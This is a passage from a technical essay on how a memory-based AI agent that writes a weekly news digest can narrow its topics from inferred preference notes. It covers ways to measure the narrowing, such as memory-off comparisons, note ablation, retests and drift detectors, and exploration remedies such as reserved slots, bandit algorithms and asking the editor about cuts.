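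3. *Set an expiry or review date for exclusions.* An inferred exclusion might lapse after three months, while one that the editor wrote might come up for review once a year. When an exclusion lapses, the topic becomes ambiguous again, which gives an agent like PAHF a reason to ask. A line at the end of the digest could read: "I've left out transport since issue 14, after one cut. Should I continue?" The agent could also retest the exclusion by showing a story. Likings need expiry dates less urgently because the editor sees their effects.

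4. *Let one clear correction outrank any number of silent runs.* A sentence from the editor is a clear correction, and so is a transport story that the editor adds by hand. The agent should rewrite the note, mark the old version as superseded, and check for copies and for other notes based on it. Of the four rules, this one has the most direct support, because PAHF's corrections worked well after preferences changed.

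It is hard to say how soon an exclusion should expire. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested a related idea by giving older results less weight when an agent decided how to use its records. Success on household tasks was 88.7% when the weight didn't fall, 96.0% when it fell by 0.2% per step, 87.3% at 1% and 90.0% at 2%. These results don't point to a general rule, and they don't concern exclusions. An agent that lets preferences lapse may also score worse in published tests. According to *Always-On Agents*, benchmarks treat stronger adherence to preferences as better, and none rewards an agent for correctly declining to apply a preference it once held. PersonaMem-v2, one of the benchmarks used for *HabitusMem*, is at least a partial exception because it includes users' requests to forget.

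A confused user can overwrite a good note with a bad one, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF doesn't deal with inconsistent or mistaken feedback. Keeping the old note makes the mistake easy to undo.

An agent can also apply a valid correction too broadly. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested how agents remember users' working preferences. Notes kept in files helped an agent follow changes over time but didn't help it keep two contexts apart, so a preference stated in one also affected the other. If the editor adds a story about a national rail strike, the agent should stop excluding major transport news, but it needn't bring back stories about rural bus subsidies.

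## Measuring narrowing in a running agent

The edit log can't show whether careful maintenance of the notes works, because edit distance falls when the agent has learned, when it has narrowed its scope, and when the editor has grown tired.

An operator with one agent and one editor can get better evidence in five steps. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating text with language models is cheap but having people grade it is expensive. The digest agent could produce fifty alternative drafts overnight, while the editor reads one a week. The procedure therefore runs the agent many times to see how the notes change the selection, and saves the editor's few reactions for judging whether the change is right. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately but apparently never all of them together. The digest figures are illustrative.

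### Step 1: Log the whole pool

For every run, the log should contain:

- the candidate pool, with a topic label for each of the hundred items
- the items the agent surfaced
- the stored preferences the agent used, in the exact wording it read
- the editor's cuts, and how long the editor had the draft.

The agent should label the topics before it selects anything and without access to the notes, so the labels can't depend on the selection. The operator should also record the model version and settings, because a model update can change the selection even if the notes stay the same.

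If the agent searches for its own candidates, the notes may influence the search terms, so transport stories may be missing from the pool itself. In that case, the log must also include the search terms, and the comparison in step 2 has to start with the search.

### Step 2: Repeat some runs with memory off

A company that runs a recommender can withhold personalization from some users and compare them with the rest. A digest with one editor has no such comparison group, but the agent can select items for the same issue again, from the same pool, without its notes. Comparing the two selections for each issue avoids having to average out differences between people. It shows how the notes change the agent's selection, but not how people respond, which a comparison between users would also show.

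One draft per condition isn't enough, because a language model can produce different drafts from the same inputs. Suppose the notes have no effect and every draft covers ten of the twenty topics at random. One memory-off draft will then contain, on average, five topics missing from the draft with notes. With ten drafts per condition, the chance that a given topic is missing from all ten drafts with notes is 1 in 1,024. Tan and colleagues drew ten answers per condition, and Wang and colleagues drew 20 for each personalized answer. The agent only has to pick items for these extra drafts, not write the paragraphs.

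Wang and colleagues also calculate a *relative coverage rate*, the number of options in the personalized answer divided by the number in the general one. If the digest agent's ten drafts cover 12 topics with the notes and 18 without them, the relative coverage is 12/18, or 0.67. The list of missing topics is more useful than the ratio because the operator can use it to decide where to look next. Class entropy also reflects changes in balance, but it depends on the number of items, so the operator should compare drafts of the same length.

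A gap between the two conditions doesn't prove a fault, because the editor may have asked for an exclusion and the memory-off agent has its own habitual choices.

The presence of personal information may also affect a model, regardless of its content. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic answers and tested them under 20 personalization conditions. They classified 57.8% of the queries as showing a general tendency and only 5.5% as specific to a profile. An operator could check for this by adding a third condition, with a notes file of the same length that covers only matters such as spelling. If the digest narrows with that file too, removing the note on transport may not help much.

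Repeating the comparison every ten issues or so would show whether the gap is growing, which Tan and colleagues couldn't measure with fixed histories. But the news also changes between issues, so the operator can isolate the effect of the notes by running the same pool with the notes as they stood at issues 10, 20 and 40. Any consistent difference then comes from the notes.

### Step 3: Remove stored preferences one at a time

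Suppose a transport story appears in six of ten drafts without notes and in none with them. To find the cause, the operator removes one note, draws ten drafts, puts the note back and moves on to the next. Everything else should stay the same, including any other entries the agent retrieved. If the agent searches its memory again after each removal, another entry can replace the missing one, and the test then measures two changes. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) freezes the retrieved memories for this reason.

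This test fails when two notes have the same effect. For example, "not interested in transport" and "skip infrastructure stories" may each be enough to exclude rail and bus news. Removing just one then changes nothing, so both look harmless. To see how common such failures are, Yang and colleagues planted false memories in the records of long conversations and checked 745 cases in which these led to wrong answers. Removing memories one at a time found 68.3% of the false memories when each case contained only one, but only 12.3% when two supported the same mistake.

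Their own method uses the *Shapley value*, a way of dividing credit or blame among several contributors. It adds the memories in random orders and averages the change each one makes. In the digest, whichever of the two notes is added first lowers the share of drafts with a transport story from 0.6 to 0, and the other changes nothing. Over many orders, each note's average is −0.3. In the cases with two equivalent false memories, this method found 83.2% of them and restored the correct answer 68.4% of the time, compared with 6.3% for removing memories one at a time.

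This method can also fail when a note has many copies. CIPHER could produce nine identical exclusions from a single cut, and the method would split the effect among them, giving each about −0.07. That is close in size to the 0.05 that Yang and colleagues treat as negligible. The operator should therefore group notes on the same subject first and remove each group together.

If the notes file is short, the operator can use a simpler check, which is to add each note alone to an empty file as well as removing each note from the full file. Either of the two transport notes would then be enough to exclude transport. Adding notes one at a time misses those that have an effect only in combination, so it works best alongside removal. For twenty notes and ten drafts per condition, the two checks take 400 drafts.

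The ordinary log can't replace these tests. Behnam shows that a log can't separate the contributions of memories that the agent always retrieves together, and an agent that reads its whole notes file every week always retrieves all its notes together. Changing the number of retrieved memories isn't always enough either. In a test with questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the system retrieved the top 3, 5 or 8 matches. Because each larger set contained the smaller ones, the log was enough to determine the value of only 0.1% of the memories. When the system also included relevant memories that it had rarely retrieved, the share rose to 79.7%, but accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. Test drafts avoid this loss of accuracy because the editor never receives them.

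#### Testing a note before using it

The same comparison can screen a new note. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a restaurant that suits a vegetarian colleague. The assistant stores a note that the user is vegetarian and later refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday.

To catch such mistakes, ConMem invents three future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where circumstances have changed so that using it could do harm. A model answers each request with and without the memory. A judge, who is not told which answer used the memory, compares the two. A separate check tests whether the memory caused the difference, since two answers can also differ by chance.

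For the note on transport, the three tests could use an ordinary pool with bus stories, a pool with no transport news, and a pool with a national rail strike. If the note changes what the agent selects from the second pool or makes the agent omit the strike from its selection in the third, its wording is too broad.

ConMem agreed with users' decisions about what to store in 75.2% of 1,079 cases. Storing everything would have agreed almost as often, because users wanted to store 72.2% of the memories. When decisions to store and decisions not to store count equally, ConMem scored 64.2%, compared with 50% for storing everything. Screening can therefore catch some bad notes, but not reliably enough to replace later tests.

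### Step 4: Retest the exclusions

Removing notes shows which one makes the agent leave out transport stories, but not whether the editor agrees with leaving them out. To find that out, the agent has to show the editor a few transport stories. Suppose the editor keeps them 10% of the time if the exclusion is right, and 80% of the time if the agent misread the editor's earlier edits.

Each keep then multiplies the odds of a misreading by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each cut divides them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Three keeps and one cut together multiply the odds by 8³/4.5, or about 114. If the operator began with odds of 9 to 1 that the exclusion was right, the odds are now 114/9, or about 13 to 1, that it is wrong.

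| Keeps in four trials | Probability if the exclusion is right | Probability if it is a misreading | Odds after the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 0.2% | 3,700 to 1 for the exclusion |
| 1 | 29.2% | 2.6% | 100 to 1 for the exclusion |
| 2 | 4.9% | 15.4% | 2.8 to 1 for the exclusion |
| 3 | 0.4% | 41.0% | 13 to 1 against it |
| 4 | 0.01% | 41.0% | 455 to 1 against it |

If the operator drops an exclusion after three or four keeps, the test catches 82% of misreadings and overturns fewer than 1% of correct exclusions. Two keeps are inconclusive, so the agent should then try a few more stories.

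The result depends heavily on the assumed keep rates. If the editor would keep 30% of the test items despite having no interest in transport, the same three keeps favour the misreading by only 5.4 to 1, and the exclusion is still more likely to be right. Test items should therefore be ordinary transport stories, not major news, with no other obvious fault that could explain a cut.

The test can mislead if a tired editor sends issues out unread. Suppose this happens to half of all issues. The editor then "keeps" 55% of the test items if the exclusion is right and 90% if it is wrong. Three keeps in four trials are almost equally likely in both cases (a ratio of 0.97 to 1), so they provide almost no evidence. The operator should therefore count a keep only if nearby corrections suggest that the editor read the issue.

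### Step 5: Watch for drift

An exclusion that passes the retest can still become outdated. The Page-Hinkley test is a standard way to automatically detect changes in a stream of observations. *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter linked to the MOA software toolkit for data streams, describes it as a variant of the cumulative sum test.

For the digest, each item scores 1 if the editor cuts it and 0 otherwise. The detector keeps a running sum, S. After item t, it adds the item's score x_t, subtracts the average score so far, m_t, and subtracts a small allowance, δ. The sum can't fall below zero:

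S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m_t − δ).

The detector signals a change when S exceeds a threshold, λ. Occasional extra cuts have little effect on S because later keeps cancel them, but a lasting increase in cuts makes S grow steadily.

The default settings for *PageHinkley* in CapyMOA, a related Python toolkit, are δ = 0.005 and λ = 50. If an editor who has been cutting two of the ten items in each issue starts to cut four, each item adds about 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.005 = 0.195 to the sum, which reaches 50 after about 256 items, or 26 weekly issues. The average m_t also rises after the change, so each item adds less over time. If the digest had already run for a year, a sum starting from zero would take about 34 issues to reach the threshold.

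More sensitive settings react faster but produce more false alarms. The suggested settings in MOA are an allowance of half the change to be detected and a threshold between 3 and 5, both in standard deviations. A score that equals 1 for 20% of items and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of 0.4, so doubling the cut rate from 20% to 40% is a change of half a standard deviation. With an allowance of 0.25, a threshold of 5 and a fixed average, the detector reacts to that change after about 20 items, or two issues. But even if nothing has changed, it raises an alarm about once every 85 items, or roughly six times a year.

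Detecting a change in a single topic takes far longer. If the editor goes from cutting 20% of transport stories to cutting 80%, each story adds at most 0.595 to the sum under the default settings. At 25 transport stories a year, the alarm would come after more than three years. If the agent already excludes a topic, the detector gets no observations for it.

ADWIN, another standard detector, compares the averages of older and newer observations and discards the older ones if the averages differ too much. These detectors are meant for much more data than the digest produces. In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, a 2023 comparison, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN took about 2,000 to 3,400 observations to detect three kinds of change. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) reports an average delay of 852 observations for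 Page-Hinkley on one dataset. The digest would take almost two years to produce 852 reactions and nearly seven to produce 3,400.

A simple rule works better for detecting that an editor has stopped editing altogether. If the editor cuts each item independently with a probability of 20%, 11% of issues go out without cuts. Three such issues in a row would happen only about 0.1% of the time, so they are a good reason to ask the editor what has changed. For changes in individual topics, repeating step 4 every few months is more practical than waiting for a detector.

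### Learning, narrowing or a tired editor

No single step identifies the cause of a falling edit distance, but together they usually can.

| Signal | Learning | Narrowing | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts per issue | Fall | Fall or stay level | Fall to almost none |
| Topics covered with notes, compared with memory off | Lower only for unwanted topics | Lower for some wanted topics | Can be lower or the same |
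| Retested items | Editor cuts most | Editor keeps most | Editor leaves them all |
| Obviously unsuitable items | Editor cuts them | Editor cuts them | Editor leaves them |

The last row is needed because a satisfied editor and an inattentive one can both leave retested items in place. An unsuitable item could be a story that ran the week before. The operator should tell the editor in advance that some drafts will contain test items, and remove any that are left before the digest goes out.

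The operator should read the table separately for each topic. It can't show whether the digest itself helped to cause a preference.

### Which recommender measures carry over

Measures of one person's selection, such as topic coverage and entropy, also work for the digest. So do measures of concentration, such as the largest topic's share of the places or the Gini coefficient. For all of these, the drafts written with memory off are a better comparison than a fixed target.

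Diversity measures that compare users don't work for an agent with only one editor. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposes five diversity measures for news recommenders. One is fragmentation, which *D-RDW* (2025) calculates from differences in the stories that users receive. Another is representation, which can be measured for a single editor because it can compare the viewpoints in a selection with those in the whole pool. This requires only a log that records both the selection and the pool.

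Calibration needs more care because it compares the topics in a selection with those in the user's history, and the agent selected the issues in the digest's history. After a year without transport, another issue without transport still matches that history. Back issues that the editor made by hand are a better reference. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) also notes that scores on these measures are not good or bad in themselves, so the operator still needs the editor's reactions to interpret them.

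### Why old logs can't answer the question

It would be convenient to estimate from existing logs how the editor would have reacted to a broader digest. Recommender researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. It uses data collected under one selection rule to estimate how well another would perform, as Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain. The standard method gives each recorded reaction a weight:

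estimated value = (1/n) × Σ (p_new / p_old) × r.

Here n is the number of recorded choices, r is 1 if the user kept the item and 0 if not, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the old and new rules would choose that item. Suppose a program included a transport story in a random tenth of 40 issues, and the editor kept three of those four stories. To estimate how many the editor would keep if every issue had one, we count each reaction ten times, which gives about 30 of 40. With only four trials, though, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to nearly 40.

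The method fails if the old rule had no chance of choosing an item that the new rule would choose, because p_old is then zero. An agent that strictly follows "not interested in transport" creates this problem. Douglas and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which choosing mostly high-reward options makes estimates less variable but risks leaving out options needed to evaluate the new rule.

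Even when the agent includes some transport stories, the operator rarely knows p_old. A recommender that draws items at random according to their scores can record each item's probability, but a language model asked to choose ten stories normally returns only a list. To get the probability that it would choose a particular story, the operator would have to add up the probabilities of every possible response that includes it. Some providers give probabilities for individual tokens, but *Causal Judge Evaluation* warns that the reliability of calculations based on these depends on how the provider's interface works.

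Repeated sampling gives only a rough estimate for rare items. If a story appears in none of 100 drafts, its probability could be zero or as high as about 3%, so the correct weight could be 33 or far more. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) instead fitted a model to reconstruct the probabilities of a coaching agent's choices. The model's predictions of which tool the agent would use had an average calibration error of about 16 percentage points. An error that large would make the weight useless for a story with a true probability of 5%.

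Newer methods don't need these probabilities. *OTROPE* (2026) matches recorded responses to those of the new system, and *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) learns to simulate what would happen. But if the log contains no reactions to transport stories, both would have to infer them from reactions to other topics.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) combines logs with newly generated outputs and a small randomized experiment, which is similar to using memory-off drafts and retests together. The operator can make the retests more informative by having a simple program, not the language model, choose the excluded stories at random and record the probability of each choice.

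## Exploring beyond the stored preferences

A few retests can show whether one exclusion is right, but keeping a digest broad for years takes regular exploration, because new notes keep appearing and old ones go out of date. Recommender researchers have developed several ways to explore routinely, though most rely on things the digest agent lacks, such as millions of users or a numerical score for every item. However, the agent can ask its editor a question and understand the answer, which few recommenders can do.

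### Exploration in a live recommender

Su and colleagues ran live experiments on their short-video platform. They mainly studied exploration that helps new or little-known videos reach viewers, which they distinguish from exploration that helps users find new interests.

Their simplest system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos, chosen for their similarity to what the user had watched. Once a video collected enough positive reactions, it lost its protected place and had to compete with the rest.

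Su and colleagues split the videos as well as the users into two groups. An ordinary test splits only the users, so both groups draw on the same videos, and a video that one group discovers soon reaches the other. That test would have missed the benefit. With reserved places, 58.5% more videos passed 1,000 positive reactions within a week. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of several thresholds between 10,000 and 10 million.

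To test whether users benefit from a larger choice, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. Like the digest's editor, these users couldn't see what was missing, so a selection can get worse for people who never complain about an omission. But the hidden videos included many that a user would never have wanted, and the platform could detect the effect only because each group made up 5% of its traffic.

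In a further test, the platform ranked videos with a form of Thompson sampling, a method that gives uncertain items a chance to rank higher. Over six weeks, users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied users rose. This result is the most relevant to the digest because it concerns the range of things each person likes. The increase is small, about a seventh of a topic for an editor who follows twelve.

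Su and colleagues warn that exploration often lowers engagement in the short term. On their platform, much of the long-term benefit comes through the shared catalogue, since one user's trial can help a good video reach everyone else. The digest's editor bears the whole burden of each trial and doesn't benefit from anyone else's trials. The live evidence therefore supports exploring, but it doesn't show how much exploration is worthwhile for one editor.

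### One exploratory slot per issue

The reserved place is also the easiest remedy to copy. Suppose the agent has dropped ten of the twenty topics and reserves one of the ten places in each issue for a story from a dropped topic, taking those topics in turn. The editor wants five of the dropped topics and would keep 80% of their stories, but only 10% of the stories from the other five. These figures are invented, and the results below are calculated from them.

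Under the keep-or-drop rule, a wanted topic one cut behind needs about 1.7 retries on average to return. If it gets a turn every ten issues, that takes about 17 issues, or four months. The actual wait is somewhat shorter because some topics get their first turn early and recovered topics leave the queue.

At first, the editor cuts the exploratory item 55% of the time (the average of 20% and 90%), compared with 20% for an ordinary item. This raises total cuts from 2 to 2.35 an issue. Over the first ten issues, the slot causes 3.5 extra cuts and brings back four of the five wanted topics on average, or less than one extra cut per recovered topic. There is also about a 41% chance that at least one unwanted topic returns, but the editor's next cuts would soon remove it again.

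The slot is much less efficient if most of the exclusions are right. If the editor wants only one of the ten dropped topics, they cut the exploratory item 83% of the time. On average, the slot causes 6.3 extra cuts and recovers 0.8 topics over the first ten issues, or about eight extra cuts per recovered topic.

The slot also becomes more irritating as wanted topics return. Once they all have, only unwanted ones are left to test, and the editor cuts nine out of ten stories in the slot. The agent can limit this by waiting longer after each failed retry, for example 10 issues before the first, 20 more before the second and 40 more before the third. In a year of 50 issues, five unwanted topics would then fill the slot ten times instead of fifty, and the editor would make about nine cuts instead of 45. When no retry is due, the slot goes to an ordinary story. A wanted topic has only a 4% chance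 of failing its first two retries, so it would rarely face the 40-issue wait.

#### Would an editor accept it?

The exploratory slot adds about one extra cut every three issues, which averages a few seconds of editing per issue. But editors may care more about how the slot looks than how long it takes, and a story on a topic they have rejected before can look like proof that the agent doesn't learn. Nobody appears to have tested how many such stories an editor will tolerate. If an editor has excluded a topic in writing, the agent should keep it out of the rotation and raise it only when the exclusion comes up for review.

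A visible label, such as "Outside your usual topics: transport", would help prevent this misunderstanding. The editor would see that the story is a deliberate trial and that a reply is welcome. If the trial weren't also labelled in the log, an operator would see the cut rate rise from 20% to 23.5% and might conclude that the agent was getting worse. The agent might also treat the cut story as an ordinary cut and write another note from it.

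The visible label may lead an editor to delete a story without reading it or to keep it out of curiosity. An operator could hide the label in some tests, provided the editor has agreed to this in advance. The log should always identify the trial.

### Scores that favour uncertain topics

A fixed rotation tries every dropped topic equally often, whereas bandit algorithms adjust how often to try each one based on the evidence.

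*Upper confidence bounds* (UCB) add a bonus to topics the agent knows little about. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used, topic a has the score

ĉ(a) + √(2 log f(t) / T_a), where f(t) = 1 + t log²(t).

For the digest, ĉ(a) is the share of the topic's stories that the editor has kept, T_a is the number of stories shown, and t is the issue number. Suppose that by issue 15 the editor has kept ten of twelve housing stories and none of four transport stories. Housing scores 0.83 + 0.89 = 1.72, and transport scores 0 + 1.53 = 1.53. By issue 25, the editor has kept 16 of 20 housing stories and has seen no more transport stories. Housing's score has fallen to 1.55 and transport's has risen to 1.67, so transport now ranks higher. This happened without any action by the editor, because transport's bonus grows as issues pass without new evidence about it.

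The exploration bonus is large because the agent has so little data. Suppose the editor keeps 80% of stories on fifteen topics and 10% on the other five. After 50 issues, the topics' scores balance when the agent has shown about 31 stories on each wanted topic and seven on each unwanted one. The editor therefore makes about one extra cut every two issues, compared with an agent that knew the editor's taste from the start. A builder can reduce the bonus, but then a wrongly dropped topic takes longer to return.

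*Thompson sampling* replaces the bonus with random draws. For each topic, the agent draws a plausible keep rate from Beta(1 + keeps, 1 + cuts), then shows the topics with the highest draws. Suppose a topic needs a draw of at least 0.8 to be included. After one cut and no keeps, it has a 4% chance, so it returns about once in 25 issues. After a second cut, the chance falls to 0.8%, or about once in 125 issues. The method never rules a topic out, but a weekly digest takes more than two years to publish 125 issues, so a topic can be absent for a long time.

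An optimistic prior helps here too. If the agent starts from Beta(3, 1), the chance after one cut is 18%, or about one issue in six. Thompson sampling therefore suits the digest only if its builder chooses the prior carefully.

Both methods need counts for each topic, which the agent's log can supply, and they work without data from other users. However, Jiang and colleagues found that exploration can speed up changes in a user's interests, so neither method guarantees that the editor's tastes will stay the same.

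### Rules that spread the selection

Some recommenders adjust the whole selection after scoring its items. On the platform of Su and colleagues, a final stage diversifies the list before the user sees it. One common way to do this is to choose items one at a time and subtract a penalty for similarity to those already in the list:

score = λ × (predicted keep rate) − (1 − λ) × (similarity).

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the issue already contains three housing stories. A fourth has a predicted keep rate of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9, so it scores (0.7 × 0.8) − (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.29. A transport story resembles nothing in the issue, but the agent's notes have lowered its predicted keep rate to 0.1, so it scores 0.07. The transport story scores higher than the fourth housing story only when λ is below about 0.56.

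Re-ranking for diversity is therefore good at stopping one favourite topic from filling an issue, but poor at bringing back a topic that the agent has inferred the editor dislikes. If the agent removes transport stories before scoring, no value of λ can restore them.

*Calibration* means selecting items in proportions that match the user's past choices. As a remedy, it has the same weakness as the calibration measure, so it has to be based on issues the editor made by hand. If 8% of the stories in those issues were about transport, a calibrated digest would carry a transport story in about four issues out of five. This works only if the editor's interests haven't changed much since.

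#### A steady supply of new candidates

Jiang and colleagues show that a growing pool of candidates can stop a recommender from showing the same items forever, but a larger pool helps only if the agent explores it. In their simulations with fixed pools of different sizes, having more candidates slowed the change in the user's interests under random choice, UCB and Thompson sampling, but sped it up when the system always picked the current favourites.

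The digest's pool of topics doesn't grow. Splitting the twenty topics into a hundred narrower ones would give the agent more to try, but the editor's 500 reactions a year would then average only five per topic. New sources might improve the stories on topics the agent already covers, but a note that excludes transport would also exclude transport stories from those sources.

### Asking about a cut

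The agent could avoid some of this trial and error by asking the editor why they made a cut and offering five answers: topic, length, repetition, source, or something else. Recommender systems sometimes ask similar questions, but a language model can also understand a reply such as "fine in principle, but we ran this last month".

In the earlier example with four explanations, there was a 30% chance after one cut that the editor didn't want transport news. Retrying with a short, new and well-sourced transport story raised that chance to 79% if the editor cut the story and lowered it to about 5% if the editor kept it. The agent could instead ask the editor for the reason. If the editor's answer is right four times out of five, with the errors spread evenly over the other explanations, the answer "topic" raises the chance from 30% to about 84%, and any other answer lowers it to about 8%.

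So the agent learns about as much from even a fairly unreliable answer as from a well-chosen retry. An answer may take five seconds, while reading a 140-word story takes about half a minute. The retry also uses one of the ten places and may not appear for several issues. If the answer isn't "topic", the agent also learns what else to fix, which it wouldn't learn from the retry.

Asking after every cut would interrupt the user about a hundred times a year. The agent should ask only when the answer would change what it does next, such as when a cut is about to remove a topic from the digest. With twenty topics, asking the first time each one is about to be excluded would mean at most twenty questions.

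The evidence for asking editors for a reason comes from simulated users. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, these users made corrections by naming the specific feature that made a product unacceptable, much as an editor might choose "length" from a list. But they always had a fixed profile to consult. White's wire editor was less consistent, so an agent shouldn't turn a stated reason into a permanent rule either.

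A question about a cut also can't reveal later changes in the editor's interests. Liang and colleagues found that their question-only agent stopped asking once its notes looked certain. Scheduling some questions by date is therefore safer, regardless of how certain the notes look.

### Showing what the digest left out

An agent can also end each draft with a line such as "Not covered this week: transport (6 stories), fisheries (3), energy (5)". This shows the editor which topics were left out, though not what the stories said, and may prompt the editor to ask for one of the stories.

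The line can list every missing topic each week, whereas the exploratory slot tests one topic at a time. Suppose an editor who wants transport news has a 10% chance of reacting to the line in any issue. The agent would then wait ten issues on average for a reaction, with an 83% chance of getting one within 17. An editor who skips the line will never react to it, so the agent shouldn't count silence as approval of the omissions.

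A program should compile this line from the log of the candidate pool, because a language model writing it after reading the notes may leave out the same topics again.

The editor should also be able to open the notes and correct them, but a note's effects aren't always obvious from reading it. For example, an editor might approve the rule "avoid stories based only on press releases" without realizing that nearly all fisheries news arrives that way. The weekly line would show that fisheries had disappeared, and a link from the topic to the responsible note would let the editor fix it. Visible and adjustable profiles helped readers of Liu and colleagues' political news recommender notice a filter bubble, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether a busy editor would keep checking after the first few weeks.

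### Relying less on the notes

Another option is to let the editor or operator decide how strongly the notes influence the selection. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) seeks a balance between anchoring and innovation when people work with an agent over a long time. Tan and colleagues cite it among the evaluations that rely largely on synthetic histories.

Telling a model to give more varied answers did little in Tan and colleagues' tests, so changing what the model reads would be a more dependable control. The agent could choose eight stories using its notes and take the other two at random from a ten-story selection made without them. If six in ten of the selections made without notes include one transport story, the chance of a transport story entering the digest this way is 0.6 × 2/10 = 12% per issue, or about once every eight issues.

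This method doesn't require a list of excluded topics, so it can restore stories that disappeared because of a combination of notes or a note that never mentions a topic. But it also ignores correct notes, so the agent should still apply the exclusions the editor wrote and withhold only the preferences it inferred. A topic that the model neglects even without notes would still need a reserved slot, because the model's habits would also affect what fills the two places.

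### Can the model decide when to explore?

It would be simpler to give a language model the log and ask it to explore when this seems worthwhile. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar judgement in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* A model had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, one correct 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each of its 50 choices, it saw how often it had picked each agent and how well that agent had done.

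Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the worse one. UCB, the comparison algorithm, mostly chose the better agent but kept checking the other. For a digest, the models' failure to keep checking is a more serious problem than their choice of the worse agent. Fifty trials are hardly enough to distinguish 60% from 50%, and picking the worse agent every time would give only about five fewer correct answers.

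In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found the same tendency in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 choices between two options. When both options succeeded 25% of the time and the models ran with little randomness, they chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. The models almost always tried the option called X first, and an early success then led them to keep choosing it. A digest agent might favour stories near the top of the candidate list in the same way, so shuffling the list before each run is a sensible precaution.

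When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models did well, earning up to 74 of the roughly 75 rewards available on average, because sticking to one choice loses little when it is clearly the best. Making the output more random didn't produce useful exploration. At the highest temperature, Gemini switched much more often, but its rewards fell to 50. However, the models could answer with only a single token, so they couldn't reason before choosing.

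Agents have the same problem on some larger tasks. In pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents often committed to an approach too soon. The researchers then barred them from starting their papers for 48 hours, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed attempts on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, to a poor choice of search direction, but only about 6% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. Early commitment appears to be most harmful when several directions still look plausible, as they do when a user makes a cut without explaining it.

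Newer models can explore much better when that is their only task. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had up to 100 steps to explore simulated environments without a goal. GPT-4.1 found about half of the important places, objects and states, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%. Exploring first also raised Claude's later success rate by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 2.0. Both models are about a year or more behind current ones, so today's models may do better. But these agents were told to explore, while the digest agent has to notice for itself that it should.

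#### Putting the rule in code

Clearer instructions may not be enough. Choi and colleagues gave models the same information as their own algorithm and told them to balance exploration with exploitation. The models often did worse than random choice. Results improved substantially when a program chose instead, using a rule called LinUCB:

score = θ̂ᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

Here x is a list of numbers that describes an option, θ̂ holds the weights learned so far, and A summarizes the options already tried. The first term predicts the reward. The second is a bonus for combinations of features the agent has rarely seen, and α sets its size. For a digest, x could include a story's topic, length and source. If the agent has shown only long transport stories from press releases, a short transport story from another source would still get a large bonus, whereas ordinary UCB would treat both kinds simply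 as transport.

Another option is to train the model to explore, but *When Greedy Wins* attributes much of the improvement from such training to more sophisticated exploitation. For one editor, a few lines of ordinary code are also much cheaper than training. The work could be divided as follows.

1. A program keeps the counts for each topic and decides which retry is due. If several are due, it picks one at random and records the probability.
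2. The model chooses a good, ordinary story on that topic and writes the paragraph. It doesn't see the inferred exclusion, which might otherwise lead it to choose a weak story or write a dull paragraph.
3. The program adds the label, records the editor's reaction and updates the counts.

This arrangement ensures a retry happens even when the model would not choose one. An auditor can also inspect the rule and the known probability of each trial. The program still relies on a model's judgement to assign topic labels, and the keep rates mean little if those labels are wrong. The model should also be able to include a national rail strike when no transport retry is due.

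The evidence for using code rather than prompting comes from choosing between agents, not news stories. But the digest needs only a small rule that works every week, and there is little reason to make it depend on how the model behaves in a particular run.

### Which remedies carry over

The table shows whether each remedy can help an agent with one editor. No one appears to have tested any of them on an agent that writes a digest and learns from unexplained cuts.

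| Remedy | What it needs | Cost to the editor | Evidence | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved slot | A list of dropped topics and a retry schedule | About a third of a cut more per issue at first, in the example | Live test by Su and colleagues, with a shared catalogue | Fully, but without the benefit of other users' trials |
| Upper confidence bounds | Keeps and cuts per topic | About half a cut more per issue, in the example | Simulations by Jiang and colleagues; tests of LinUCB by Choi and colleagues | In part, because the data are few |
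| Thompson sampling | The same counts and a suitable prior | Occasional unwanted stories | Live test of a variant by Su and colleagues | In part, because retries can become very rare |
| Re-ranking for diversity | Predicted keep rates and a similarity measure | Some less relevant stories | In use on the platform of Su and colleagues, but not tested separately | In part, because it rarely restores excluded topics |
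| Calibration | Issues the editor made by hand | Low, unless interests have changed | Reasoning only | In part, because the agent's own issues are no guide |
| New candidates | Topics that keep growing in number | More unfamiliar stories to judge | Theory and simulations by Jiang and colleagues | Not at all while the topics stay the same |
| Asking about cuts | An editor who answers | Seconds per question, but an interruption | Simulated users in tests by Liang and colleagues | Fully |
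| List of omissions | A log of the whole pool | One line to read per issue | Indirect, from Liu and colleagues' news recommender | Fully |
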